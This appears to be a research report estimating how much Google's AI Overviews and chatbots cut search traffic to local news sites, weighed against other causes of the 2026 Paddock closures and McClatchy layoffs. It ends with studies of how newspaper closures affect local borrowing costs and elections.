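The lowest rate comes from the audit by Xu and colleagues. Every day they collected the trending queries that Google lists in 19 categories. A program on a server in Virginia then typed each query into a fresh copy of Chrome, so earlier searches could not affect the results. Each query counted equally, no matter how many people had searched for it.

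Only 9.8% of the sports queries brought up an Overview, and excluding sports queries raises the overall rate from 13.7% to 17.8%. Many trending queries are also short, often just a name. Two-word queries brought up an Overview 3.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for queries of six words or more.

Pew found AI summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025, and the randomized experiment found them on 42% in early 2026. Both figures came from people's own searches. Growth in AI summaries probably explains most of the difference, since Similarweb's estimate of the share of American searches showing them rose from 15% to 43% in the year to mid-2026.

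For local news, the audit's category figures are more useful than its average. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries, 9.6% of law and government queries, and 9.8% of sports queries, so about 10% is a reasonable low estimate for a paper that mainly covers councils, courts and school teams. A paper with many health or business guides would probably be more exposed, since the rates in those categories were about 26%. The rate can also jump during a big event. On the day NASA launched the Artemis II moon mission, 32.1% of all trending queries brought up an Overview.

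### Whether news loses less than other subjects

Advertising data suggest that news has lost less traffic than other kinds of publishing. Index Exchange, an online marketplace for advertising space, counts the requests that websites send it for advertisements. Grant reports that in 2025, across 1,200 publishers, requests from news and politics fell by 7%, compared with 14% for the whole marketplace and 40% to 50% for health and careers. Index Exchange attributes the smaller fall to news having less exposure to AI Overviews. However, the requests come from all page views, including those that didn't start with a search, and their number also depends on how many advertisements publishers put on a page.

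The pattern is the same in Britain. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight large publishing groups by their trade body, the Association of Online Publishers. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, Google referrals fell by about 5% at news publishers and 18% at consumer and business publishers. Referrals to articles on news topics rose by 2%, but referrals to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, and those to food and drink guides fell by 54%.

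A change from one quarter to the next can reflect the season or a big story, so these figures are weak evidence of a long-term trend. Reeves's forecast that Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes the overall 7.1% fall repeats every quarter. That would be a loss of about 26% a year, less than the 40% Chartbeat later recorded.

Estimates from individual companies vary. DPG Media, which owns 80 online brands in Belgium and the Netherlands, told smartocto, a newsroom analytics company, that AI Overviews had reduced the total reach of its news sites by 1% to 5% at most. But *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)* (De Marchi, 2026) reports that the click rate on news queries at the Swiss daily Le Temps has fallen by 40% since Google introduced Overviews in Switzerland in March 2025. The paper's overall audience stayed stable. A newspaper can therefore lose many clicks from news searches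 without losing many readers, especially if most of them arrive some other way.

### What happened when Overviews reached France

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode for French-language searches on July 22, 2026, much later than in Britain. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) used this delay to compare seven French news sites with six British ones. If the launch had caused a sudden loss of readers, traffic to the French sites should have fallen relative to traffic to the British ones after July.

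In the year to September 2026, the median French site lost 26.4% of its search visits, and the median British site lost 31.6%. Total visits to the French sites had started to fall in April, soon after Google updated its rankings. That update lowered the positions of 239 French domains and raised those of 17, according to the search data company Sistrix.

The comparison rules out a very large immediate effect, but it could easily miss one of 5% or 10%. In year-over-year change, the French sites were seven percentage points behind the British ones in July and ten behind in August, but ahead in September. With only 13 sites, a few unusual results can move the median by that much.

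Smyrnaios also examined 161 queries that brought readers to three large French news sites. Queries with an Overview supplied 0.3% of the clicks in early July and 19% in September. The September share was 2.9% for queries seeking information and 61.4% for navigational queries, in which people look for a particular brand or service.

Only 12 of the queries brought up an Overview, and none of those 12 was about current news. They included "amazon", "meteo paris" (Paris weather) and "programme tv" (television listings). The listings query brought Le Figaro 361,000 clicks in September, compared with 260,000 from its ten biggest information queries combined. Local papers that depend on similar service pages could lose advertising income even if no fewer people read their reporting.

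Ahrefs studied a broader group of 963 domains and found that median clicks fell by 8.8% between the four weeks before the French launch and the nine days after it (Fernandez, 2026, *AI Overviews*). Nine days in the middle of the summer holidays are too few to establish a lasting effect.

Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, reported no sudden fall in its audience about seven weeks after the launch, in an interview described in Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*. In November, The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026) reported similar comments from him. But Le Monde gave no separate figures for search, and it is a poor guide to county newspapers because its apps supply 36% of its traffic and it has content agreements with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta.

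### A rough estimate

The share of search visits that a newspaper loses to AI Overviews is the share of its former search clicks that came from searches that now show an Overview, multiplied by the share of those clicks that the Overview removes.

The second number was about 40% in the randomized experiment. For the first number, the high estimate below uses the experiment's activation rate of 42%, and the low estimate uses the 10% suggested by the audit's rates for politics, government and sports. These rates count searches rather than clicks. But when the experiment hid the Overviews, searches that would have shown one produced nearly as many clicks as other searches, so the share of clicks should be similar to the share of searches.

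| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Former search clicks exposed to Overviews | 10% | 42% |
| Reduction in those clicks | 40% | 40% |
| Search visits lost | 4% | 17% |
| All visits lost, if search supplied one third | 1% | 6% |
| Advertising lost per month by the smaller example site | $200 | $840 |

The one-third share may be too high. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, reports that search supplied 12% of page views at Chartbeat's North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026. If search had supplied only 12% of a site's visits before the losses, the high estimate would reduce total visits by 2%. But the Chartbeat figure understates how many visits start with a search, because Chartbeat credits only the first page of a visit to the search engine and counts later pages as internal traffic.

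The French data give another way to estimate the loss. Smyrnaios measured clicks after the launch, so the figures leave out any that the Overviews had already removed. If the affected queries lost 40% of their clicks and now supply 19% of the total, they used to supply about 28%, and the sites have lost about 11% of all their clicks. The same calculation for information queries alone gives a loss of about 2%. The 11% may be too high because most of the exposed clicks came from navigational queries (searches for a particular website), on which the experiment found no clear effect.

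#### How the estimate compares with the records

Medium-sized publishers in Chartbeat's data lost 47% of their search visits. The high estimate of AI's effect, a 17% loss, would account for about a third of that decline, and the low estimate, 4%, would account for less than a tenth. Large publishers lost 22%, and the high estimate would account for most of that.

Overviews that reduce clicks by 40% cannot explain the whole loss at small or medium-sized publishers, because search visits would fall by only 40% even if every search produced an Overview.

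Similarweb's activation rates imply that Google's Overviews were already reducing search visits by 6% at the start of the year to July 2026, and by 17% at the end. That increase would have cut visits by about 12% over the year, compared with the 40% fall that Chartbeat recorded.

The gap is wider for total visits. PennLive lost 34% in a year, and Wills reports losses of 25% to 50%, but Overviews are estimated to account for a loss of only 1% to 6%. A site that gets a third of its visits from search would have to lose all its search traffic to fall by 33%. PennLive may depend on search more than that, since its owner, Advance Local, has built unusually large online audiences for the size of its cities.

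#### How the assumptions affect it

The experiment did not cover phones. If an Overview removed 60% of clicks on phones, a newspaper whose search readers all used phones would lose 25% of its search visits in the high case, equal to 8% of all its visits.

The estimate also assumes that losing a search visit doesn't reduce later visits. If each lost search visit also meant one fewer direct visit later, the high estimate for the loss in total visits would double to 11%, still well below the losses Wills reports.

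On the other hand, local papers may lose less than the low estimate suggests if many people search for them by name.

Xu and colleagues found that Google still displayed sponsored results alongside Overviews, and sometimes above them, so readers who stay on the results page can still see Google's ads. They counted ads on the cited pages by looking for frames that matched a public list used by ad blockers, a method that misses ads that load in other ways.

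### Ranking changes and Google Discover

Newspapers also lose visits when Google ranks their pages lower or recommends them to fewer people. The largest recent losses of this kind came from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. Readers see the feed without searching, so AI Overviews don't account for the visits a paper loses when it disappears from Discover.

If a publisher combines Discover and ordinary search traffic in its records, growth in Discover can also hide a fall in search, and a later fall in Discover can look like a loss to AI. According to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*, search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, almost the same share as in early 2019. But that total included Discover, which had become the main source of visits from Google.

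Discover traffic has since declined too. In Chartbeat's network, it fell by 16% between December 2024 and December 2025, about half the drop in Google Search traffic.

In February 2026 Google changed how Discover selects articles. Grant reports that Syracuse.com, a news site in upstate New York, lost 36% of its article placements in the feed. Most of the losses were in Florida and California, and its audience in New York held steady. One measure of the Discover audience for CBS6 Albany, a New York television station, fell by 90%, again mainly because it lost readers outside New York.

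Losing distant readers can sharply reduce a site's traffic without reducing its local readership. The site loses advertising income from those readers, but probably few subscriptions. According to Grant, Mather Economics also found that publishers were losing occasional readers faster than regular ones.

### AI Mode and chatbots

The estimate for Overviews leaves out AI Mode and chatbots, which also reduce visits. In the experiment, people who stayed with AI Mode made about a third fewer organic clicks per search than the control group. At that rate, publishers would lose about 3% of their search visits for every 10% of Google searches that moved to AI Mode. This is a rough estimate because so many people assigned to AI Mode dropped out.

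Regular ChatGPT users in the household browsing study eventually made about 39% fewer searches than before. It is not known how many local newspaper readers have made the same change.

AI Mode and chatbots could make AI's total effect considerably larger than that of Overviews alone. But even with the high estimate for Overviews, they would have to remove 36% of the remaining search visits to account for the whole 47% loss at medium-sized publishers. For that to happen, nearly everyone would have to cut back on searching as much as the regular ChatGPT users did, or move to AI Mode. Ranking changes and weaker demand for news therefore probably explain at least some of the loss.

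Chatbots send few readers to news sites. ChatGPT referrals to sites in Chartbeat's network more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of page views. Generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest American news sites in July 2026, according to Tobitt. Reuters had the highest share, at 1.7%, while The New York Times had 0.2%.

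These visitors may be more valuable than most. Dreyfus says that people who reach Le Monde from ChatGPT subscribe at 26 times the rate of those from Facebook and 260 times the rate of those from Discover. Le Monde has not published the rates themselves or the number of visitors, so outsiders cannot tell how many subscriptions this brings. A free local site has no subscriptions to sell, so it would earn little more from these visitors than from others.

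## Newsrooms that closed or shrank in 2026: southern Illinois and McClatchy

Nearly three American newspapers closed every week between July 2025 and August 2026, according to Medill's State of Local News report of October 2026. Paddock Publications and McClatchy made some of the deepest cuts. Paddock closed more than a dozen small papers in Illinois, and McClatchy, a national chain with large websites, laid off more than 90 journalists. Lost search traffic may have contributed to McClatchy's cuts, although its debts and falling subscriptions are better documented. Paddock blamed rising costs, and no published figures link its closures to AI summaries.

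### Closures, start-ups and jobs

The Local News Initiative counted 170 closures in that period, up from 136 in its previous report. The newer count covers about 14 months, so the rate rose only slightly, from about 2.6 closures a week to 2.8.

Another 26 counties lost their last local source of news, bringing the number of news deserts to 238. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) describes this as the largest one-year rise in at least five years. The Local News Initiative (2025) had reported an increase of seven the year before. It also counted 1,524 counties with a single remaining news source, where one closure would create a news desert.

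Most of the new deserts are in the Midwest. Illinois lost 30 papers, all small or medium-sized, and Iowa came second with 15.

Medill also counted 75 start-ups over the past year and about 300 over the past five, most of them online. In earlier reports, it found such sites mainly in and around cities, so they seldom replace a rural weekly. One exception is Southern Illinois Source, a nonprofit that launched in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant and plans to pay students and freelancers to cover the region's news deserts. At the $60,000 per reporter assumed earlier, the grant would pay for fewer than two reporters for a year.

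Many newspaper jobs disappeared before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. NPR Illinois (2024) reported that Illinois lost 54% of its newspaper workers, about 4,600 positions, in the decade ending in 2023. Nationally, newspapers cut more than 7,000 jobs between 2022 and 2023, compared with a few hundred the year before. The latest layoffs came in late summer 2026, when McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. made severe cuts.

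Medill's researchers attribute the year's closures mainly to shrinking revenue and the rising cost of newsprint, fuel and other materials. Some owners also retired without finding a buyer. Industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026 because print advertising is slumping and digital income is growing more slowly. AI summaries could have contributed to the slower digital growth, but they have little effect on the cost of newsprint.

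### Paddock's closures in Illinois

Local News Initiative's *Paddock closes at least 13 Illinois newspapers, adding five new news deserts* (2026) reports that Paddock, based in the Chicago suburb of Arlington Heights, owned 20 papers until June 2026, when it closed at least 13 of them. In May, Paddock had agreed to sell its suburban daily, the Daily Herald, to Alden's Tribune Publishing. Dirks, Van Essen & April, an advisory firm that announced the sale, said Paddock would concentrate on its downstate weeklies and a niche publishing division, but within weeks Paddock had closed most of its downstate papers.

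Seven of the closed papers served central Illinois. The six that served southern Illinois included the Harrisburg Daily Register, the McLeansboro Gazette, the Vienna Times and the Gallatin Democrat. The closures turned Gallatin, Hamilton, Johnson, Pulaski and Saline counties into news deserts. These five account for almost a fifth of the national increase in news deserts.

Medill's October report describes a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, from Alexander County to Edwards County, with essentially no local journalism. Alexander and Edwards were already on Medill's list of news deserts in 2024, and Paddock's June closures removed papers from the counties between them.

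The main newspaper left in the region is the Southern Illinoisan, whose three news reporters and two sports reporters cover an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. The paper's decline also began before AI Overviews. In December 2023, five months before the Overviews launched, Lee Enterprises sold it to Paxton Media Group, which laid off all the unionized news and sports staff, according to NPR Illinois' *The Southern Illinoisan was sold* (2023).

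#### What the owner said

Paddock announced the closures in the papers' final issues, citing higher prices for gas, paper and other materials. It promised to send subscribers a Paddock paper from a neighboring county instead. Emery, in *Newspapers in Girard, Virden, Palmyra last issues were June 3*, found the same explanation in a letter on the front pages of three Macoupin County papers.

The notices also mentioned a declining staff and "challenges in the evolving media landscape". That phrase could include AI summaries, but it could equally refer to Facebook, the loss of classified advertising or most other pressures on newspapers since 2005. The passages that Emery and Medill quote do not mention search engines or AI.

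Leonard (2026), in *And Here...We...Go!*, calls the explanation an excuse. He says Paddock's group of papers around Pana, in central Illinois, had 14 employees when Paddock bought it in 2017, five after cuts that continued through the pandemic, and one by June 2026. He also says Paddock lost Nokomis readers' trust when it moved the newsrooms of five papers into one office in Pana. Leonard contributed to most of these papers and now runs a competing news service, so he knows them well but is not neutral. If his numbers are right, most of the staff had left before AI Overviews could have affected the papers.

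The sale of the Daily Herald is another possible cause. Small papers often depend on a larger sister paper for printing, accounting or cash, and they may become too expensive to run without it. It is unknown whether Paddock's weeklies depended on the Daily Herald for any of these. Paddock did not immediately respond to Medill's request for comment.

Illinois law made it harder for anyone else to take over. Since January 2025, news organizations in the state have had to give employees, local governments and potential buyers 120 days' notice before selling a paper, but they can close one without that notice.

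#### How much the papers could have lost online

Paddock's notices included no figures for web traffic or digital revenue, so its losses from AI summaries can only be illustrated with a hypothetical example. Suppose a weekly's website gets 30,000 page views a month, a third of them from search, and earns $15 per thousand views. Search then brings in $150 a month, or $1,800 a year. Under the high estimate in the previous section, Overviews would remove 17% of that, or about $300 a year.

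If the same paper had been spending $10,000 a year on newsprint, an 18% price rise would cost it another $1,800 a year, as much as it would lose if every search visit disappeared. A weekly with ten times the web traffic would lose about $3,000 a year to Overviews. Unless these papers had unusually large websites or sold many digital subscriptions, AI summaries were probably a minor cause of their closure.

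Another Illinois publisher gave an even broader reason for closing. *Illinois Biz Journal is closing after 25 years* (Roush, 2026) quotes the managing editor as saying that revenue was falling "across the board". That would include any digital income, but the journal gave no breakdown.

### McClatchy's September layoffs

AI search is more likely to have affected McClatchy, whose large websites depend partly on readers outside their home cities. The company publishes 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star and The Sacramento Bee.

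On September 10, 2026, McClatchy announced layoffs at 17 of its publications. The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, counted more than 90 unionized workers laid off, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026). *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reported that day that some papers had lost as much as 30% of their staff, but later counts for individual newsrooms were higher. The most detailed accounts are *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), *McClatchy's biggest misstep* (Mecia, 2026), and *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud* (Tofel, 2026).

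| Newspaper | Jobs cut | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Herald | 20 unionized journalists and 5 managers, about a quarter of the newsroom | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Idaho Statesman | 10 of 18 reporters and 3 of 4 editors | Mills Rodrigo |
| Charlotte Observer | At least 8 people, about a quarter of the newsroom | Mecia |
| Lexington Herald-Leader | More than half the news staff | Tofel |
| The Kansas City Star | Most of the local government reporters | Tofel |
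| The Sacramento Bee | The entire sports staff | Tofel |
| The Fresno Bee | Two accountability and investigative reporters | Tofel |
| The News Tribune, Tacoma | The reporter covering city hall and local schools | Mills Rodrigo |

Tofel puts the Miami cut higher, at a third of the newsroom, and says it included the city hall reporter and almost all the news staff of El Nuevo Herald, the Spanish-language edition.

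#### The reasons McClatchy gave

McClatchy told employees in a memo that it had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years in the hope of keeping subscribers. Over that time, its revenue from readers fell by 41% while its spending on local news stayed about the same. Management concluded that it could not keep paying for reporting that did not interest subscribers.

These figures do not show how much of the loss came from AI search. The memo covers about five years, and AI Overviews existed for less than half of that time. The passages that Tofel and Mecia quote also do not separate print subscriptions, which were declining anyway, from digital ones.

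Tofel, a former newspaper executive who helped found the investigative newsroom ProPublica, disputes that McClatchy had maintained its investment. Prices rose by a little over 20% in those five years, so the same budget would have paid for about a sixth less reporting. Readers may have canceled because they were getting less for their money. If so, the latest cuts will drive away more readers.

Mecia blames McClatchy's strategy of chasing clicks. McClatchy merged with the parent company of Us Weekly in 2024, and the celebrity magazine's articles regularly appear on the Charlotte Observer's website. Mecia argues that clicks on these articles bring in too little advertising money to support a local paper. He writes for The Charlotte Ledger, a newsletter that competes with the Observer, but his argument fits the advertising rates described earlier.

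An anonymous person close to McClatchy's decision-making told The New York Times that AI did not drive the layoffs and attributed them to "business performance in some areas". That makes it less likely that McClatchy was simply replacing reporters with software, but AI search could still have been one of the reasons business was poor.

#### What the chief executive said about AI search

McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, blamed AI for a 40% fall in web traffic to the company's 29 papers, according to a recording of a staff meeting earlier in 2026 described in Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. He attributed half of the fall to people using "answer engines" instead of Google and said he believed the other half came from Google's AI summaries.

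Straight Arrow presents the 40% as a fall in all web traffic, although Hunter talked about Google searches when he explained it. If he meant all visits, 20% is well above the previous section's high estimate of 6% for a site that gets a third of its visits from search.

If Hunter meant only visits from search, his 20% is close to the high estimate of 17%. The other 20%, from people who had stopped using Google, would mean that about half of McClatchy's search readers had cut back as much as the regular ChatGPT users in the household study. That is possible, but Hunter offered no evidence for it. He also had a reason to emphasize Google's role, since McClatchy had sued Google in January over its advertising business.

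The figures that executives gave at a later meeting, on November 6, have a similar problem. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, reports that unique visitors had fallen by 39% in a year and paid digital subscribers by 17%. But at the start of that year, in November 2025, McClatchy closed its Washington bureau and its entire real-time news operation, which covered breaking stories, according to the media newsletter Status. Such desks usually produce many quick articles on popular subjects, so closing one would reduce traffic even if search engines had not changed. Google's February 2026 change to Discover, which led other local sites to lose many distant readers, may also have contributed.

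Separating these causes would require McClatchy to publish its traffic by source and by type of article.

### Debt and ownership

McClatchy's financial trouble began long before generative AI. It merged with Knight Ridder, another newspaper chain, in 2006, shortly before newspaper advertising collapsed. A company memo refers to the $5.6 billion merger and to a 2018 debt refinancing (McClatchy, 2019). McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020, and Chatham Asset Management, a New Jersey hedge fund, acquired it that year. Aggressive cost-cutting followed, according to Nieman Lab's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026).

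McClatchy is still paying off debt. At the November meeting, chief financial officer Joe Settineri told staff that the payments consumed much of the company's profit, and compared them to a mortgage that a homeowner must pay or lose the house. This suggests that the newspapers earn more than they cost to run, and that a company with less debt could have kept more reporters.

Debt also makes any loss of traffic more dangerous. Interest and repayments stay the same when readers leave, so a modest fall in revenue can remove most of the money left after those payments. Some of the cuts could therefore have required both AI search and debt, and it may be impossible to say exactly how much each contributed.

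Tofel blames hedge-fund ownership more directly. He argues that investors who care only about money keep cutting until a paper has no profit left, and then close it or give it away. He estimates that hedge funds and private-equity firms now own about three-quarters of the country's largest metropolitan papers. His argument explains why McClatchy keeps shrinking, but a family or nonprofit owner facing the same fall in revenue might also have had to lay people off. To measure the effect of ownership, researchers would need to compare papers with similar finances and different owners.

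### Project Catalyst

At the November meeting, executives told staff that McClatchy's traditional local news model was no longer viable. They presented a replacement called Project Catalyst. The meeting was off the record, but Nieman Lab obtained the audio.

McClatchy's chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, described an "AI-native operating model" in which AI agents do repetitive work across the company, including in some core functions. He said the savings could help "keep the business afloat". McClatchy already uses about a dozen AI tools. Some predict which subscribers will cancel, forecast revenue or look for potential advertisers, and another rewrites reporters' stories at different lengths.

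The company is also starting four new sites, called Student Section, Saltwater South, Crime Hunter and Camp & Country. They have the support of a business that McClatchy bought in 2024, Trend Hunter, which uses AI to identify consumer trends and sells products, including a $249 red-light therapy cap. A new Content Innovation Lab, led by former ESPN executive Patrick Stiegman, will produce material for the sites.

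The new sites may also lose traffic to AI search. McClatchy calls Saltwater South a "digital lifestyle brand", and in the British figures discussed earlier, how-to and food guides lost much more Google traffic than news did. Selling products or building a following on social media could offset some of that loss. Settineri told staff that the existing business had to stabilize before the new projects could succeed.

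#### How the staff responded

Kristine Sherred, a food reporter in Tacoma who chairs the Washington State NewsGuild, said staff wondered why the company had invited them. "Our takeaway was that it wasn’t about news," she said. Her paper no longer has a reporter dedicated to the city.

Journalists had been resisting McClatchy's use of AI for months. In May 2026, reporters at several papers withheld their bylines from stories that the company had repackaged with AI, and Sherred's guild went on strike over pay and limits on the technology. In July, journalists at papers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that bars McClatchy from replacing staff with AI or using it to impersonate journalists.

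Two months later, the layoffs reduced the Idaho Statesman's newsroom to nine people. Bryan Clark, an opinion columnist who lost his job there, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration if McClatchy used AI to do the work of the people it had laid off. Under The Sacramento Bee's contract, introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there, said the word "directly" leaves the company a lot of room.

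Nieman Lab reports that Originality.ai, which sells AI-detection software, estimates that AI generated up to 20% of the articles in McClatchy's newspapers in recent months. Such detectors are imprecise, and a high share would not show whether AI had replaced reporters or only reworked their stories.

### Sorting the causes

The table separates facts documented in records and announcements from claims made by the companies and their critics. A documented event did not necessarily cause the closures or cuts. Newsprint prices rose, for example, but only Paddock's accounts could show whether the increase made its papers unprofitable.

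| | Paddock's Illinois papers | McClatchy |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Newsprint prices rose; Paddock agreed to sell the Daily Herald a month before the closures | Bankruptcy and a hedge-fund takeover in 2020; layoffs at 17 publications in 2026 |
| Asserted by the owner | Higher costs made the closures necessary | Readers' payments fell by 41%; debt takes much of the profit; AI search reduced traffic |
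| Asserted by critics | Years of staff cuts and consolidation weakened the papers | The hedge fund cut too deeply; management relied on clicks |
| Unknown | Each paper's profit, web traffic and digital income | Revenue from search, and how much of it AI removed |

McClatchy comes closest to naming AI search as a reason for cutting staff. But Hunter blamed AI search for lost traffic, while the September memo attributed the layoffs to falling consumer revenue. To link the lost traffic to the layoffs, McClatchy would have to show how much advertising and subscription income it lost because of the drop in search visits.

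### What would show that AI summaries closed a newsroom

Researchers could answer the question from a newsroom's accounts if these showed how much it earned from search visits before AI Overviews and how far its total income fell short of its costs when it closed. If the income lost to AI was larger than the shortfall, the newsroom could have covered its costs without the summaries. If it was smaller, the newsroom would have fallen short anyway, and the summaries increased the shortfall.

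Under the high estimate, Overviews would cost the smaller site in the earlier example, which has a million page views a month, about $10,000 a year in advertising and perhaps $11,000 in first-year subscription income. If the site was losing $50,000 a year, it would still have lost $29,000 without Overviews, but if it was losing $15,000, it would have made a profit without them. A fairly small effect on traffic can therefore close a newsroom that was barely breaking even, as many small papers were.

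Google's Search Console can help publishers identify why the visits disappeared. It shows how often their pages appeared in search results, in what position, and how often people clicked. If a page appears as often and in the same position as before, but gets fewer clicks once an Overview appears for the same searches, the Overview is the likely cause. If the page appears less often, Google may have lowered its ranking, or fewer people may be searching for the subject.

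Comparing newspapers would give stronger evidence than any single set of accounts. McClatchy's papers would suit this comparison because they share an owner, its debt and its AI plans. Researchers could rank them by how much of their revenue came from informational searches before May 2024. If AI summaries caused serious harm, revenue at papers near the top and bottom of the list should have followed similar trends until then, but fallen more at those near the top afterwards. Layoffs would be a less reliable measure, since executives can cut staff at a healthy paper to support a weak one.

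Researchers could compare how much the closure rate changed after AI Overviews arrived among rural weeklies with websites and among those that appear only in print. Comparing the rates themselves could mislead, because print-only papers may be poorer and more likely to close in any year. If both rates rose equally, newsprint prices, lost advertisers or retiring owners would be more likely explanations than AI.

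Such a study would be difficult because only about 3% of American newspapers close in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 3% to 4% at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 5,300 papers in each group, but the whole country has only around 5,400. Detecting a doubling, from 3% to 6%, would take about 750 in each group. Revenue and staffing can change at every paper every year, so researchers could probably detect an effect on them with a much smaller sample.

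## What happened in places whose newspapers closed

After American counties lost a daily newspaper, their local governments paid more to borrow, and companies' local facilities paid larger penalties for breaking federal rules. Researchers have also linked closures to less competitive elections and more corruption, though with less certainty. Most of this evidence comes from newspapers that closed before Google launched AI Overviews. The evidence helps estimate what a community would lose if AI summaries took away the money for reporting, provided that shrinking a newspaper has similar effects to closing one.

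### Borrowing costs

Cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds, many of them to local investors. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied bonds from 1,266 counties that had a daily newspaper at some point between 1996 and 2015. It examined 204 closures in counties that had three or fewer dailies beforehand. It compared bonds from those counties with bonds from other counties in the same state and year, adjusting for each bond's rating, size and length and for each county's population, income and job growth.

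Starting three years after a newspaper closed, local governments paid 0.055 percentage points more interest on new bonds, so a county that would have borrowed at 4% paid 4.055%. Gao and colleagues waited three years because municipal bonds trade rarely and their prices adjust slowly. The increase was 0.106 percentage points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a project such as a hospital instead of from taxes.

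If a county borrows $20 million and repays it all after ten years, an extra 5.5 basis points of interest costs $11,000 a year, or $110,000 in total. For a revenue bond, the extra cost is $21,200 a year, or $212,000 in total. Gao and colleagues give a figure of $650,000 because their average bond issue was $65 million and they rounded the increase to ten basis points. At 5.5 basis points, the same issue would cost about $358,000 more.

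The extra cost of a single $20 million loan would not cover a reporter at the $60,000 assumed earlier. But a county that took out one such loan every year would eventually have ten outstanding and pay an extra $110,000 a year, nearly enough for two reporters.

The advocacy group Rebuild Local News has extended the estimate to the whole country. Its June 2026 report, *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, which Murphy co-wrote, applies an increase of 8.6 basis points to about 2,000 counties without a listed newspaper. This total is much less reliable than the original study, because Gao and colleagues left out the 1,863 counties that had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015. Those counties may not pay the same extra cost as places that lost a daily.

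#### Why lenders charge more

Gao and colleagues propose two explanations. Without reporters watching, officials may spend carelessly or agree to poor deals, which makes the government more likely to have trouble repaying its debts. Investors also know less about what they are buying, so they want a higher return.

Several changes after closures fit the first explanation. Government pay rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all wages in the county, or about $1.4 million in the median county. Governments employed about four more people per 1,000 residents. Tax revenue rose by about $85 per resident, and the gap between spending and tax revenue widened by about $53, which implies that spending rose by about $138. Governments also became more likely to negotiate bond sales instead of inviting competing bids, which generally costs more, and to refinance old bonds early, which almost always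 loses money.

Higher spending is not necessarily wasteful, since the extra employees could be teachers or nurses. The bond prices are better evidence that investors worried about repayment. Yields rose by about 6 basis points on uninsured bonds but only 3.6 on insured ones, which an insurer promises to pay if the government can't. The second explanation also has some support, since the prices at which investors traded the same bond varied about 5% more after a closure.

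#### Whether a weak economy explains the increase

A declining county might lose both its newspaper's advertisers and its ability to repay debt. In that case, the decline would have caused the closure, and keeping the paper open would not have kept borrowing costs low.

The counties that lost newspapers were not obviously in decline. Their average income was $35,210 per person, compared with $33,440 in counties that lost none, and their employment grew slightly faster. But a slump just before a closure might not show up in averages over many years, so Gao and colleagues made further comparisons using revenue bonds.

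| Counties compared | Change in yield after a closure |
|---|---|
| Counties that lost a newspaper (main estimate) | +10.6 basis points |
| The same counties, relative to a neighbor of similar population with its own newspaper | +7.3 basis points |
| Counties with one to three newspapers before the closure | +10.3 basis points |
| Counties with four or more newspapers before the closure | No clear change |

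A regional slump should have raised borrowing costs in the neighboring county too. If economic trouble caused both the closures and the higher yields, yields should also have risen in counties that still had several papers. The second comparison is weaker because counties with four or more dailies include places like Los Angeles County, which differ from small counties in many ways.

Gao and colleagues also used the spread of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers. Its arrival nearby made a closure about ten percentage points more likely and raised yields by 4 to 6 basis points. They attribute this increase to the closures Craigslist caused, but it is an average across the counties Craigslist reached, including those that kept their newspapers. If the additional closures alone were responsible, each would have raised yields by 44 to 61 basis points, four to six times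 the main estimate. Something besides closures therefore probably contributed to the increase. Craigslist may have weakened newspapers that stayed open, or it may have reached places where borrowing costs were already rising.

### Local elections after the Cincinnati Post closed

The Cincinnati Post published its last edition on December 31, 2007. Its owner and the owner of the larger Cincinnati Enquirer had chosen that date in 1977, when they agreed to share their business operations for 30 years. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009) used this agreement to help separate the effects of the closure from those of local decline, which can itself cause a newspaper to close. The Post was failing and had lost almost 90% of its circulation, but a local slump in 2007 could not have affected a closing date set 30 years earlier.

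"Do Newspapers Matter?" covers 48 towns in northern Kentucky before and after the Cincinnati Post closed. Of the stories that the Post and the Cincinnati Enquirer ran about each town in 2004, the Post published between 55% and 100%, so some towns lost much more coverage than others when it closed. Elections became less competitive in the towns that had relied most on the Post, even though the Enquirer increased its coverage there.

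For roughly every ten percentage points of additional reliance on the Post, the estimates imply 1% to 8% fewer voters. Estimates that give larger towns more weight also imply about 0.1 fewer candidates per seat, $500 less campaign spending per candidate, and a rise of 16 to 19 percentage points in the share of seats that incumbents won.

These numbers are very uncertain. Most are not statistically significant, and the results for candidates and incumbents change direction if every town is weighted equally. The largest estimate for incumbents cannot be taken literally, because it implies that their share of seats would rise by more than 100 percentage points in a town that got all its coverage from the Post.

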